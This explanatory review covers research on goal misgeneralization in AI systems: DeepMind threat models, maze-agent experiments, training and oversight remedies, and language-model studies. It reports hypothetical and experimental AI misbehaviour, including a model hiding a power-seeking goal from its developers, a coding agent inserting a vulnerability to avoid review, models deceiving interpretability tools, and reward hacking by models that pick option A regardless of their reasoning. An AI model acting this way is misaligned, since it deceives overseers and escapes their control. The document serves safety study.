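In November 2022, DeepMind's AGI safety team included goal misgeneralization in its account of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. For *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the team reviewed published threat models, which describe how such a catastrophe would happen. The post sorts them by technical cause (specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, or both) and by path to catastrophe (a single power-seeking system or complicated interactions between many systems). Five models combined both causes with a power-seeking system. The team found none in which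 goal misgeneralization led to catastrophe through interactions between many systems.

The researchers then asked which story would be most likely if misaligned AI had caused a catastrophe. They agreed on a mixture of the two causes, with slightly more of the risk coming from goal misgeneralization. In their story, developers train a large model on human feedback. The model becomes a planner with an unintended goal, seeks power, and hides this from the developers. Because the researchers assumed a catastrophe had happened, their answer is not an estimate of how probable one is.

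They also defined correct feedback more strictly, as feedback that rewards exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. Rewarding a deceptive model for a good action therefore counts as correct feedback. But a single bad rating among millions makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if that rating had no effect. The researchers acknowledge this drawback.

A reader objected that parts of the story are unnecessary, since human raters already reward answers that fool them, so training can select for deception without any power-seeking plan. One of the post's co-authors, speaking only for himself, replied that he would put the odds at about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. He added that the assumption is useful because, if the AI knows it is doing something its designers don't want, researchers can try to extract that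 knowledge.

DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) names specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two possible sources of misalignment. The paper's definition of goal misgeneralization is looser than the original. It requires an unintended goal that fits the training data and produces undesired outputs in new situations, but it does not explicitly require that the system be capable of the intended task. Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper (2025) and *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment Team* list the same two sources of misalignment.

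The risk that most concerns Shah and colleagues in the 2025 paper is deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues an unwanted long-term goal and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They think three things have to come together:

- The ability to plan while running, which they consider very likely as capabilities increase.
- Specification gaming, which is common enough that training will probably reward some misaligned goal.
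- Goal misgeneralization that produces undesirable long-term goals, which they rate anywhere from "very unlikely" to "plausible".

They were least certain about goal misgeneralization because they had seen examples of it, but none that produced long-term goals. Their estimate fits the evidence from 2022, when the agents' wrong goals were things like picking up a shield or following a partner.

To show how several goals can fit the same training, Shah and colleagues describe a system that writes code and is rewarded for how many of its proposed changes go into use. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. When its developers give it more freedom, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it add further code without review. But the system pursues exactly what its developers rewarded, so by the 2022 distinction it is at least as much a case of specification gaming as of goal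 misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues list the faulty reward among the causes.

Goal misgeneralization also limits what a developer can prove about safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. In one kind, the developer argues that the system must be pursuing the intended goal because training rewarded only that goal. Shah and colleagues see goal misgeneralization as a significant challenge to this argument, because nobody knows how to show that training covered enough of the situations the system will face.

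Shah told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. He still saw some risk from generalization when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 paper was still the best statement of the team's overall vision. They don't use the term "goal misgeneralization" in the summary, but one of their investigations is relevant to it. A model had seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the team traced the behavior to ambiguous instructions.

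## Predicting and preventing the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations. Otherwise the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves, which fail when something changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it later, because an agent that did well in training must have been pursuing something that earned reward there.

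These conditions hold for almost any realistic task, but they are not sufficient for goal misgeneralization, because inductive bias may still lead the agent to learn the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended objective, or that give the agent something to aim at more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure how simple each goal was for the network, so we can't yet use it to predict which goal an agent will learn.

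### Color, shape and the random seed

Maze II seemed to reveal one such bias, since an agent trained on yellow lines usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. To investigate why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They noticed that the original game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which hid the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, but most of their first 100 agents still preferred the gem.

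But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line. The agents receive an image as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. In a version with black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line, and this preference explained a little over half of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Much of the apparent preference for color over shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of color channel.

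The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting values and the training levels. In another batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing one trained agent may therefore reveal little about what the same procedure would produce next time, and training a frontier model hundreds of times to find out is too expensive.

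### Training on one goal after another

Developers usually train modern AI systems in several stages, so a system's goals may depend on more than the last stage. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with agents that look for colored shapes in small mazes. They trained 12 agents on one object each, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each on a second object, which produced another 96 agents. Each maze contained only the current goal. An agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every step that didn't.

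Brown and Young then put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colors or shapes that no agent had trained on. They ran each agent 100 times per pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings rank players:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

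Here V_A and V_B are the scores of the two objects. If an agent's choices were erratic, scores fitted to some pairs would not predict the others. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the rest, excluding near-ties, although nothing in training had required such consistency. The figure is an average over about 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

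Shape usually outweighed color, the reverse of Maze II. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. Neither study seems enough to conclude that neural networks in general favor color or shape.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and hindered it from learning to value the new one. For example, an agent already trained on another red object learned to value crosses much less from a red cross than an untrained agent did. Reversing the order of two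 such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for this. That is fair for the averages but less so for individual agents, given how much the seed mattered in the color study.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, "latent policy gradients", replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object is a list φ of ten features (four colors and six shapes), each marked 1 if present and 0 if not. The object's value to the agent is

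v = φ · S w,

where S is a table of numbers that represents how strongly training on each feature affects that feature and the others. The predicted probability that the agent reaches a lone object before time runs out is e^v / (1 + e^v).

The simulation repeatedly adjusts w to make the agent more likely to reach its training goal. A parameter τ keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable, so the adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. For a second goal, the simulation starts from the final w for the first goal.

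This explains both effects of earlier training. With one object in the maze, each stage moves w only in the direction of the current goal's features, so much of what the agent learned earlier survives. If the agent already values red, a red cross starts out closer to 1/τ, which leaves less to learn about crosses.

The fitted S also predicts how far a preference spreads. If w starts at zero, training on a goal g gives another object φ′ this share of the goal's value:

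(φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

For an agent trained on a red cross, the denominator is about 12.6. The numerator is 7.9 for a blue cross and 3.7 for a red diamond, so the blue cross gets 63% of the goal's value and the red diamond gets 29%.

Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and compared the resulting predictions with those of simpler alternatives. The errors below are KL divergences, which measure how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones; 0 is a perfect match.

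| Prediction based on | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| The last goal only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| All goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | not applicable |

Predictions are much less accurate if they use only the last goal, but ignoring the order of the goals makes them only slightly less accurate when the model is fitted to all agents. The full method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 88% of clear cases, or 79% in a comparison that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It did almost as well on training histories held out from the fitting, with an error of 0.153.

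That result is good for such a small model, but the researchers knew in advance which ten features mattered, and nobody has a list like that for a language model. In the color study, an observer who listed "yellow" and "line" as the features would have missed that the agents were using individual color channels.

### Training where the agent does worst

An alternative is to design training that exposes whatever proxy the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which Krueger co-wrote, starts from the observation that a rare failure hardly affects average performance.

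Suppose each level gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the proxy fails completely in 1% of training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy averages 0.99, compared with 1 for a perfect policy. If training only has to get within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this policy. The policy's regret, the gap between its reward and the most any policy could get, is 1, the maximum, in the levels where the proxy fails and 0 in the others. An adversary that chose levels to maximize regret would choose the levels where the proxy fails, and the agent could no longer do well by pursuing the proxy.

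The researchers call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended objective. In a "distinguishing" level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than a set amount, C, short of the best possible score on the intended objective. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in deployment.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward to within a tolerance ε. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible reward there. This shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not that it is likely, since the theorem doesn't account for inductive bias.

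Their second theorem concerns minimax regret, which means minimizing the largest regret an adversary can find. A policy within ε of the optimum on this measure is also within ε of the best possible reward under any mix of the same levels. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is best in every level and has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε even in its worst level, and mixing levels cannot raise the average regret above the worst case.

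The guarantee holds only if training can include the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. The researchers acknowledge that designers may well get the reward wrong in such unusual cases. Minimax regret would then train the agent heavily on a faulty reward, and the result would be specification gaming.

They tested the idea in three gridworlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, about 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing ones to avoid the failure in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that greatly helped in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

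The regret-based methods store high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. In the corner maze, all of these methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. ACCEL, the most advanced, also makes small edits to stored levels. When the researchers gave it the exact maximum reward for each level, it was very robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 0.001%.

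Outside such simple games, researchers usually can't calculate that maximum, so they use the highest reward the agent has earned in the level. This estimate is too low if the agent has never played the level well. In Keys and Chests, this error made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. The methods also can't replay a kind of level that has never appeared in training. When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

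### Deferring, inspecting and cross-checking

DeepMind's first listed remedy is more varied training data, but Shah and colleagues concede that developers can't anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. In one of their imagined cases, an AI scheduler trained before 2020 might learn to book restaurants for someone who wants to meet friends safely, because its training data included no pandemic that made restaurants unsafe.

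Another proposal is to keep several hypotheses about the goal and ask a person when they conflict. The flight-booking program could keep both sets of weights and ask the traveler before choosing between the cheap daytime flight and the expensive night flight. It is hard to decide how much disagreement should trigger a question. A system that requires unanimity may ask constantly, while one that averages its hypotheses depends heavily on how plausible each was rated at the start. Representing all the hypotheses that fit also takes a lot of computation. Trinh and colleagues later studied agents that detect unfamiliar situations and consult an expert, incurring a penalty when they do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests that such work may be needed when no level that distinguishes the goals is available before deployment.

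Interpretability research studies a model's internal computation, so developers could in principle use it to select a model that behaves well for the right reasons. Shah and colleagues warn that developers might instead select a model that deceives the interpretability tools too.

The cheese-maze study is a small test of how much such tools can find. Mini and colleagues changed one of the 32,768 internal values at the layer they studied, and the agent often headed for the corresponding place in the maze. The agent was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all eleven cheese-tracking channels steered it slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still. The researchers concluded that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. The eleven channels therefore gave an incomplete picture, even though the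 network was fairly small and its likely goals were already known.

DeepMind's last proposal is to use models to evaluate other models. In debate, for example, two models earn reward for credibly pointing out flaws in each other's actions. Shah and colleagues say only that an evaluator sharing a model's parameters would "ideally" reveal when the model "knows" it is misbehaving. This would not help with an agent like the one in CoinRun, which presumably has no knowledge that the coin was the intended goal.

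An evaluator can also misgeneralize. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict what a human engineer would say. The two goals lead to different judgments on code written to fool the engineer, which is where an evaluator would be most useful. Some evidence supports using models to check each step of another model's reasoning, but it comes mainly from mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, points out that this evidence doesn't show such checkers can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

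### Evidence from language models

Many recent reports of language models behaving badly after training are not clean examples of goal misgeneralization. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. But the training data in those experiments often consist of harmful advice or reward hacking (exploiting a faulty reward), so the model generalizes from feedback that was already bad. The same is true of agents that learn to look correct because their raters reward the appearance of correctness.

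Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, used a correct reward but built the failure into the model beforehand. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. This selected Alice, including her refusals, so accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63% and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

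Their mathematical model treats the language model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

π_w(y|x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y|x)

Here w_i is the weight of policy i, and π_i(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning shifts weight toward the policies with the highest training reward. If several tie for the highest, the one that started with the most weight pulls further ahead of the others. This is one way a slight initial bias could decide between two goals that earn the same reward. Real training also changes the policies themselves, however. And because the researchers had taught the model to refuse, the experiment shows that correctly rewarded training can have this effect, but not that it happens naturally.

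Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) provide the cleanest case in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice math problems whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct on every example, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled, and compared them with models trained on shuffled options.

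After the biased training, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, compared with 26% after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 31% rather than 82%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Some of the affected models could still do the math. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that the answer was 2, option D, and then chose A. A strict check of the numbers found this mismatch in 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a language model acting as judge found it in 66%, so the true rate is uncertain.

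The models that retained their math skills meet DeepMind's definition, especially those that recovered after a little more training. They are a weaker example than the coin agent, which needs its running and jumping skills to reach the wrong place. Choosing A takes no skill, and the agents-and-devices test would probably classify a model that does this as a device following a fixed rule. The early stages of training had also rewarded answering before any reasoning, which may have encouraged the models to separate their answers from their reasoning.

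Qwen2.5-1.5B's habit of choosing A extended beyond math, to 72–80% of 50 general-knowledge questions, compared with 24–32% after ordinary training. When Mishra and colleagues asked it to recommend a career, it chose killing people for money in 84% of 50 attempts if that was option A, and never if it was option B. After they trained it for another 200 steps on math problems with shuffled options, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.
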